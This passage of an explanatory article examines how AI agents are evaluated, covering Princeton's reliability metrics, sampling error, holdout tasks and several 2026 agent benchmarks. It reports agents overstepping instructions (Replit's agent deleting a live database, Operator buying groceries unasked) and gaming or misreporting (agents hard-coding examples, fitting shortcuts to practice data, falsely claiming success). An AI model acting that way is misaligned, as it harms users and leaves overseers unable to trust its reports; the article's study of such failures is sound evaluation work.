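Now give both agents five attempts at each task. Agent A's pass@5 is 0.80, because extra attempts don't help with the two tasks it can't do. Agent B's is $1 - 0.2^5$, or nearly 1. For pass^5, A gets 0.80 again, while B gets only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A further measure, *outcome consistency*, uses the agent's success rate $p_t$ on each of $T$ tasks:

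$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36.

A company using agent A can find out which two kinds of task the agent fails and give those to people, but with agent B the company would have to check everything.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure such differences, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how far an agent repeats its behaviour under the same conditions. Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when conditions change slightly. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often an agent breaks rules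 during ordinary work and how much harm that could do, excluding deliberate attacks and the agent's values.

They split these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 (best). Then they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had passed a check. The agents repeated each task under normal conditions, then faced reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from its output. Results still varied, partly because rounding inside the model depends on how busy the server is.

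Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. The table shows an older and a newer model from each of two companies on the τ-bench tasks. The figures come from the tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for Google's models, *Provider*.

| Metric | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
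| *Success rate, for comparison* | 60.3% | 79.5% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Consistency: outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Consistency: types of action | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Consistency: order of actions | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Consistency: cost and time | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Robustness: tool failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Robustness: changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
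| Robustness: rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Predictability: calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Predictability: discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Safety: rules kept | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Safety: mildness of violations | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

### Consistency

Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Many could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under identical conditions. GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench was 19 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its outcome consistency was only 0.03 higher.

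That small gain is weak evidence in either direction. The paper specifies five runs per task, but the published τ-bench success rates are consistent with three runs on each of the 26 tasks, or 78 attempts in all. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs have the same outcome and 1/9 if they don't. On that basis, GPT-5.2's score corresponds to full agreement on 20 tasks and GPT-5.5's to full agreement on 21.

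A small number of runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B from the opening example has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but in five runs it will solve some tasks every time by luck. Its measured consistency would average 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three.

Outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The least accurate of the 15 agents solved only 17% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others, because it nearly always failed. Very accurate agents must also score highly, since an agent with an average success rate of $a$ scores at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. This dependence may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more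 because they have more ways to solve a problem, but small models may also just fail more tasks on every attempt.

The first version of the metric had a mistake in its formula, which four readers pointed out. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, that formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, so a task that an agent solved four times in five scored the same as one it solved about half the time. The range of 30% to 75% in *New paper*, a summary for general readers by three of the researchers, comes from the old formula and is best read as the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome.

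The other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. It uses the same types of action equally often, so it scores 1 for types of action. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four steps, so it scores 0.5 for order. Across the 15 agents, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for types of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but vary their order, which makes their work harder to audit. But the two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap between them has no clear meaning.

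For cost and time, the score is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the typical variation between runs as a fraction of the average. The agents scored 0.68 to 0.81, so the resources they used for the same task typically varied by 21 to 39%. They varied most on GAIA, where agents browse the open web.

### Robustness

Each robustness score is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. The group capped the scores at 1, so chance variation pulls them down slightly. Rewording produced the lowest of the three scores for 13 of the 15 agents. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal success rate, falling from 47% to about 32%. Newer models did better. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% on the same test, and rewording did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench.

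GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, with instructions to imitate hurried typing and keep all the information, but some rewordings changed the request. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A reworded version in the paper asks about Paris directly, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. In an example from a different level of rewording, a passenger's "3 checked bags" became three bags that might or might not be checked. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore come from agents responding correctly to a different request.

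Rewording the task hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few possible tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the task can start a different search, and each later step builds on that search.

Most agents scored close to 1 for tool failures, but that test was mild. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, with errors such as timeouts. According to the pseudocode in the paper, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. The share of calls in which the agent saw an error was therefore about

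$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.021.$$

An agent that made 20 calls had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one error. The high scores show that agents can handle an occasional failure, but not how they perform when a service is down all afternoon.

The format changes were more demanding. A flight database might return `flightNumber` instead of `flight_number`, and "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Most agents also handled these changes well, though Rabanser and colleagues note that they did not test many of the ways real systems change.

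### Predictability

The predictability scores use the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each agent reported after a task. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the success rate. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded. If one picks a success and a failure at random, it is the chance that the agent gave the success the higher confidence, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing. The *Brier score* combines the two. For confidence $c_i$ and result $y_i$ (1 for success and 0 for failure) on each of $N$ attempts, it is

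$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. For some models, the better calibration is probably a by-product of a higher success rate. An agent that always says it is 100% sure gets 0.59 for both calibration and Brier score if it succeeds on 59% of attempts, and 0.81 for both if it succeeds on 81%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, respectively, have almost exactly these scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash's discrimination is 0.52, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which conversations a person should check.

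GPT-5.5 shows a more useful kind of progress. It succeeds about as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its calibration is 0.89 and its discrimination is 0.72. A company could let it handle the cases in which it is most confident and send the rest to staff. Discrimination can matter more than calibration here. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to choose which cases to check.

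A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a public research review site, objected that a model's statements about its own confidence are a poor measure of uncertainty and change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most customers have no better option, because companies rarely let them see a model's internal probabilities and few have the data to train a separate program to predict failures.

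### Severity of failures

A success rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought groceries without asking the user to confirm. On a benchmark, either incident would count as one failed task, just as a misspelt name would.

The safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the violations are. GPT-4o read the record of each attempt and looked for violations, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The group gave mild violations a weight of 0.25, moderate ones 0.5 and severe ones 1, and counted only the worst violation in each attempt. The combined score is

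$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

They left the safety score out of overall reliability, which is the average of the other three dimensions. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a disaster on 1% would score highly for safety, so including that score would raise its average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, whatever the agent's other scores.

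The safety score is also an average, so it has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a mild violation on 4% of tasks. A buyer therefore needs to know the frequency and severity of violations separately, and preferably to have a list of what went wrong.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The share of attempts without a violation, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 67% for the weakest agent to 99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Financial errors were the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were mild or moderate, but GPT-5.5's severity score of 0.40 on τ-bench implies an average severity weight of 0.6, which is worse than moderate. That figure apparently comes from five attempts out of 78, so one more or one fewer severe case would change it a lot.

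Rare disasters are almost impossible to measure on this scale. If an agent completes *n* independent attempts without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true disaster rate is still about 3/*n*. For 78 attempts, that is nearly 4%. Aviation, which Rabanser and colleagues present as a model, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of the incidents at Replit and OpenAI. They base this on matching each incident to a metric after it happened. A real test would be to score agents before release and check whether the low scorers caused more incidents.

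### Has reliability fallen behind?

The study's main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Across the 15 agents, average success rates ranged from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the two scales aren't comparable, because even an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. It is fairer to compare how far agents fell short of a perfect score. The failure rate fell about fourfold, from 83% for the least accurate agent to 20% for the most accurate, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Between the same two agents, the shortfall in reliability fell about twofold, from 0.31 to 0.15. By this measure, reliability still improved more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is smaller.

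Results on GAIA support the finding better because they compare successive models on the same scale. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Its consistency differed most, at 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

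Some people object that reliability will improve on its own as agents become more accurate, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but argue that agents are far from that point and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash supports their argument, since the two agents had nearly the same success rate but differed greatly in how informative their confidence was. The objection is stronger for consistency, which has to rise as an agent approaches perfect accuracy.

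Varied behaviour can also be an advantage. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the metrics or drop those that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable advice for a buyer, but it means no single reliability score is right for everyone. The PREreview reviewer asked for guidance on choosing the weights and whether related metrics were counting the same strength twice. They may well be, because the Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability and rises with accuracy in agents that are always confident.

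The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results, and they plan to test products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before the final version, they found two faults in the GAIA scaffold and fixed them. Agents had been able to open a file containing the answers, and every task with an Excel spreadsheet had failed because a piece of software was missing.

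In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three other benchmarks, which cover software repair, data transformation and calls to software functions. They found the opposite pattern for robustness. The agents coped well with reworded instructions but were "systematically brittle" when the structure of the task changed.

The two studies changed different things, which could explain the disagreement. To change the format, the Princeton study renamed fields or wrote dates in a different style. Raj and colleagues also renamed functions throughout a project's code, added decoy functions to the documentation, and moved a bug report into a simulated issue tracker, where the agent had to find it. That last change adds a step to the task, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is fragile. Neither study supports a general claim that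 agents are more sensitive to wording than to structure, or the reverse.

Raj and colleagues proposed an improvement to one part of the method. An agent's actions vary between runs of the same task, so a different sequence of actions after a rewording may not be caused by the new words. Their statistical test therefore requires several runs of both the original and the altered task. It compares how similar runs of the same version are to each other with how similar they are to runs of the other version. If the alteration makes no difference, the two similarities should be equal on average, and any gap beyond chance is the effect of the alteration. In describing their own experiments, however, they mention only one run of each original task, which is too few for this test.

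### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even a plain success rate is less certain than it looks. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and its *n* tasks are a random sample of the work it might do, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 60% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. On the 26 τ-bench tasks, a single run by an agent that scores 80% has a margin of about 15 points. The 2.6-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.1%) and GPT-5.5 (79.5%) is therefore no evidence that one is better than the other.

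Repeating the runs helps some agents more than others. With *T* tasks and *K* runs of each, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_t) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]}{K}\right)}.$$

The first term comes from differences between tasks, and the second from chance differences between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second. Suppose agents A and B each take a test of 50 tasks, and after one run both have a margin of error of about 11 points. After five runs, B's margin falls to about 5 points, but A's is still 11 because its repeated runs always give the same results. Learning more about agent A requires new tasks.

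Evaluators don't all report this uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues say that agent benchmarks typically report a single score from a single run, though this is their impression rather than a count. Their own error bars show one standard error, which readers have to double to get a 95% margin. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard instead shows the lowest and highest score across runs, along with how often each agent solved each task. This range shows how much the runs varied, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

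Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* gives the number of runs and a margin for each score. It lists GPT-5 at 69.2 ± 2.1% in one category of task, from three runs. The margins match the standard error for about 480 independent attempts, but three attempts at the same task are not independent. If an agent got the same result on all three attempts at each task, the correct standard error would be about 1.7 times as large. The leaderboard also gives GPT-5 a score of 0.0 ± 0.0 in the category that tests timing. The formula gives a margin of zero whenever every attempt fails, but nobody can be certain from a few hundred failures that an agent will never succeed.

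### Assistants and unattended agents

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the output, from automation, in which the output is the final action. A programmer loses a minute rejecting a coding assistant's inconsistent suggestion, but an inconsistent customer-service agent gives one passenger a refund and denies it to another in the same position. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore work well as an assistant but poorly unattended. Rabanser and colleagues think human review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults.

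*New paper* estimates that when an agent works alone where the stakes are high, the pattern of its failures matters until its accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An airline with 10,000 refund requests a day would make 100 wrong decisions a day at 99% accuracy, ten a day at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%.

They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such figures, but concede they could be wrong. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They expect progress to slow instead, with the step from 90% to 99% about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is their judgement, as they have no data on agents at that level.

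Proving that an agent had reached that level would also be hard. By the 3/*n* rule, an airline would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its agent is at least 99.9% accurate, and about 300,000 to show 99.999%. The airline can accept lower accuracy if it limits the damage a wrong decision can do, for example by requiring a supervisor to approve any refund above $500.

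## Do agents that score well on a benchmark do well on tasks they have not met?

Running an agent many times on the same 26 airline tasks shows how consistently it handles those tasks, but buyers and researchers usually care about how it handles others. A score is good evidence of that only if the test was new to both the agent and its developers.

### What a benchmark has to hold out

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the broader the claim about an agent, the more its test must differ from anything its developers have seen. They distinguish four levels of generality, and in 2024 they sorted 17 agent benchmarks into them:

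| What the agent is supposed to do | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | School mathematics problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change | Booking flights on a site that may be redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
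| Tasks in any domain | Using the web and controlling robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

At most five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, including those whose designers had only said they would add one. Seven had no holdout at all and no announced plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level the designers had in mind, and without knowing the level, a reader can't tell what a high score is supposed to show.

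Agent benchmarks need holdouts more than most tests do because the benchmarks are small, often a few hundred tasks, and developers can write knowledge of the tasks straight into the scaffold. In the extreme case, an agent that looked up each answer in a table would score 100%.

STeP led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written rules for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit involve opening a user's profile, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This rule would fail if the site changed its address format, or on a forum that used a different one. WebArena's sites never change, and the benchmark had no held-out tasks on other sites, so this weakness could not lower STeP's score.

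STeP's developers wanted reusable rules for tasks known in advance, which is a sensible aim for a company that automates the same chores every day. The score is misleading only as a measure of general skill on the web. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse the developers of cheating. They hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, since closing a shortcut once is easier than checking every agent for it. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do far worse on unfamiliar sites but did not test it on any.

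### Live websites

Real websites change quickly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real sites. Of these, 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution.

Online-Mind2Web is a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Developers had recently reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older test on 15 live sites. When people graded six agents on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 computer-use agent completed 56%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. One of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which did about as well as the three newer ones.

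However, the new tasks were also harder. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer in it. The agent solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from the new set. It solved nearly half of the new set's easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, so WebVoyager seems to have been about as hard as those. Claude 3.7 solved 90% of the easy tasks and Operator solved 83%. Harder tasks could therefore explain most of Operator's drop from its WebVoyager score.

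Browser Use had also reported close to 90% on WebVoyager, but it completed only 30% of the new set. Harder tasks explain less of this fall, because the averages in the paper imply that the four weaker agents, including Browser Use, solved only a little over half of the easy tasks. Browser Use's earlier score came from WebVoyager's automatic grader, which often passed failed attempts when the agent falsely reported success. When Xue and colleagues applied that grading method to Browser Use's attempts on the new tasks, its verdicts matched human judgments only 71 to 79% of the time. They had also told all the agents not to use Google, which removed a shortcut available on WebVoyager.

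Later results on live sites vary widely. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the best score on Online-Mind2Web in 2025 was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. *ClawBench* (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, including tasks that require submitting something, not just reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse there than on existing web benchmarks. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported a success rate of 33% in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026).

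The leading agents in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) scored 98% on 52 newly written tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, seeing only screenshots and acting only through clicks and keystrokes. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder and found none that was fair and still separated the best models on browser use.

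That result rules out any general claim that agents fail on web tasks they haven't met. It doesn't show that agents would do well on 144 unfamiliar sites, because the 52 tasks use three famous programs from one company. The grader also gives partial credit, so 98% is a share of the points available, whereas the other web tests count completed tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are also much newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. So we don't know how much of the gap between 33% and 98% comes from the unfamiliar sites.

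### Agents built to order

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall, but the result is easy to misread. Each test involves a coding agent, which the paper calls the builder, and a second agent that the builder writes.

In the ten Creation tasks, the builder gets an empty folder, two example cases and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. It can submit its work repeatedly and receives scores and comments on the examples. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the builder has never seen. A language model grades the output against a list drawn from the requirement.

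Five builders each attempted all ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. In 11 of these, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the two examples, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One builder had hard-coded the two examples.

The 9.9 is therefore the score of software that coding agents wrote, not of agents that had done well on an established benchmark and then met a new one. Wang and colleagues also designed the unseen cases to test parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so the cases were not a random sample of similar work. If the requirement says that the agent must translate tables but neither example PDF contains one, an agent that ignores tables could score 100 on the examples and fail on the next document. That would be a serious failure by the builder to follow its instructions, but not a failure to generalize from examples. Many of the finished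 agents also barely worked. The researchers traced runs on unseen cases across the Creation tasks, and 58% of those runs failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

The five Optimization tasks are a cleaner test of transfer. In each, the builder receives a working agent and tries to raise its score on an existing benchmark, such as OSWorld. The practice tasks and the unseen tasks come from the same pool. On average, the builders raised scores by 13.1 points on the practice tasks and by 1.8 on the unseen ones.

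On PinchBench, one of these benchmarks, two builders based on DeepSeek models gave the agent rules telling it to look for keywords in each task and follow a prepared script for that kind of task. The rules raised its scores on practice tasks by 8 and 59 points, but lowered its scores on unseen tasks by 15 points in both cases. They resemble STeP's rules, except that a coding agent wrote them.

Some of the lost gain was probably luck, because the researchers kept the version that scored highest on the practice tasks. If a builder submits ten equally good versions, one will score highest by chance, and its advantage will disappear on new tasks.

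Giving the builder more examples helped only up to a point. On PDF translation, two examples raised the average score on unseen cases from 0 to 34, and four gave the same score as two. On a task that turns documents into slides, two examples raised the average from 4 to 34, but with four it was only 15. These averages come from three runs each, and single runs vary widely. In a repeat of one editing task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33, 33 and 91. It was the newest OpenAI model among the builders, so the study has no results for the GPT-6 models.

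Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, made a similar comparison with newer models and found a much smaller gap. They gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. On 21 of the tasks, they used the same formula to score the finished work on cases the agent had been given and on hidden cases. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. When asked to forecast their scores on the hidden cases, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average.

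The gap grew as the hidden cases became less like the given ones, which is what the holdout framework implies. It averaged 11 points where both sets came from the same source and 24 where the hidden cases differed by design. The two largest gaps, 67 and 70 points, came from tasks in which a model had to detect faults in unfamiliar machines or fill in missing parts of satellite images of unfamiliar regions. A developer who tested only on familiar machines would have seen every submission to the fault-detection task score perfectly.

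### Starting from a bare machine

Coding benchmarks usually give the agent a computer on which the project already runs. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026; a different group from AgentSWE's) makes the agent set up the project itself. Each of its 51 tasks supplies a published research paper, its code and a nearly empty Linux machine. The agent has 10 to 60 minutes to install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden program then checks the installation by running a short version of the experiment. For every task, the researchers had written an installation script that passed this check, so all 51 were possible.

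Five models ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.5%, Grok 4.20 on 11.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 7.8%.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped by itself before reaching any limit. It reported success in 60 of those cases and partial success in another 32. The two weakest models account for 70 of the 102, and some of their checks did little more than load a library. The stronger models made a subtler mistake. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped by itself in 12 of its 25 failures. Each time, it had run a substantial check and reported success, but the check was too weak or tested the wrong thing.

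In one such case, the paper described a more efficient way to adapt a language model to new tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's library, tried it on a toy model and reported that the work was finished. The real experiment crashed immediately because it also needed a standard package for loading language models, which the agent had not installed.

DeployBench doesn't measure how far scores fall on new tasks, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same agents on familiar ones. A success rate of 51% may mean only that the tasks are hard and the time short. But the benchmark shows that an agent can be good at editing a project someone else has set up and still be poor at setting one up. OWE-Bench points to the same weakness in judging finished work. The agents checked their work often, but their checks resembled the cases they already had, and telling them to check more did not raise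 their hidden scores.

### Three reasons for a lower score

One explanation for a fall on new tasks is that the model had memorized the old answers, as OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified showed can happen. Another is that the developers, or the agent itself, had fitted a design to the old test. The third is that the new tasks are harder, in which case scores would fall even if nobody had seen the old ones. Critics tend to assume one of the first two, and defenders the third. (A faulty grader can also inflate the old score, as it probably did for Browser Use.)

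Comparing a model's results on older and newer tasks can reveal memorized answers if the newer tasks appeared after its training ended. Memorization is unlikely to explain the lost gains in AgentSWE's Optimization tasks, because the practice and unseen tasks came from the same public benchmarks and the model had probably seen both or neither.

A holdout can detect a fitted design only if it changes whatever the design was fitted to. New tasks from the same pool were enough to expose the PinchBench scripts. Exposing STeP would have required a different forum, because its rule for finding profiles works for every user of WebArena's forum.

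Researchers can check how hard the new tasks are by measuring the time that people need, or by running a simple agent that nobody has tuned to either set. Xue and colleagues' search agent served this purpose. A group of agents can also provide a comparison. In OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon lost 35 points on the hidden cases, about twice the median loss of the other 13 models. All 14 models faced the same hidden cases, so harder cases can't easily explain why Argon lost so much more. The agents' code suggests that Argon had fitted its work to the examples. On the database task, for instance, it had added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. The half of Argon's loss that is typical of the other models could come from harder cases or from a tendency in all the models to fit their work to the examples.

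### When scores fall but rankings hold

The argument that rankings matter more than exact scores also applies to new tasks. The usual measure of whether a ranking carries over is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ agents, with $d_i$ the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here are five imaginary agents:

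| Agent | Known tasks | Rank | New tasks | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 82% | 1 | 50% | 3 | 4 |
| W | 78% | 2 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| X | 74% | 3 | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 60% | 4 | 41% | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 45% | 5 | 30% | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The average score has fallen by 21 points, but that has no effect on $\rho$. If every agent had lost exactly 21 points, $\rho$ would be 1.

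The result depends heavily on which agents are compared. Among the top three alone, the squares still add up to 6 but $n$ is 3, so $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$. The old benchmark would have helped someone avoid agents Y and Z, but anyone using it to pick the best of the top three would have picked the worst. Five agents are also too few to prove much, since about one random ordering in nine would give a correlation of 0.7 or more.

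The best evidence for stable rankings comes from image recognition. For years, researchers compared their programs on the same test photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and many people suspected that the programs had become fitted to those photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs ranked in largely the same order, and improvements on the old photographs went with slightly larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder and that years of reusing the old ones had caused little of the suspected fitting.

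Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses this to defend benchmarks in general. He argues that models' scores apply only to the dataset they were measured on, but that their rankings carry over to other datasets. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it. They trained well-known model designs on it from scratch and found that the designs ranked as they had on ImageNet.

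A second argument is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research group Epoch AI has combined dozens of benchmarks into a single index on this basis. It assumes that model $m$ has one overall capability $C_m$, and that benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, so that

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

If one number per model fits the scores well, a model's results on old benchmarks are a good guide to its result on a new one. But the scores would correlate strongly even if the skills were quite separate, as long as developers improved all of them from year to year. In 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham also found a second, smaller pattern in which Claude models tended to be better at agent tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their overall capability would suggest.

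### Does this hold for agents?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from OWE-Bench, where Cole and colleagues ranked the 14 models on the cases the models had been given and on hidden cases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked fifth on the given cases and eighth on the hidden ones. In a smaller comparison, DeployBench's five models ranked in nearly the same order on artificial intelligence papers as on computer systems papers, with a correlation of 0.8.

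Scores in the two groups of models ranged from 1% to 55% in OWE-Bench and from 8% to 51% in DeployBench, so most of the gaps between models were hard to reverse. In OWE-Bench, the order of models with similar scores depended on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when agents had an eighth of the normal time or less, but Fable 5.2 led by 10 points with the full time.

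Rankings also agree less between different kinds of work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites Exgentic, a study of six varied agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In AgentSWE, the five builders' average scores correlate at 0.6 between Creation and Editing, but at −0.5 between Creation and Optimization. With only five builders and one attempt at each task, either figure could be due to chance.

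Agents probably also differ from image classifiers because of how they are trained. The ImageNet programs mostly learned from the same pictures, so comparing them largely meant comparing their designs. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some train their models much more than others do on material that resembles the benchmarks. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer language models the same practice material for two popular tests of knowledge and mathematics, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. This suggests that the defence is weaker for language models unless they have had similar preparation. Developers of agents can also fit the scaffold to the benchmark.

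### Ranking agents by predictive validity

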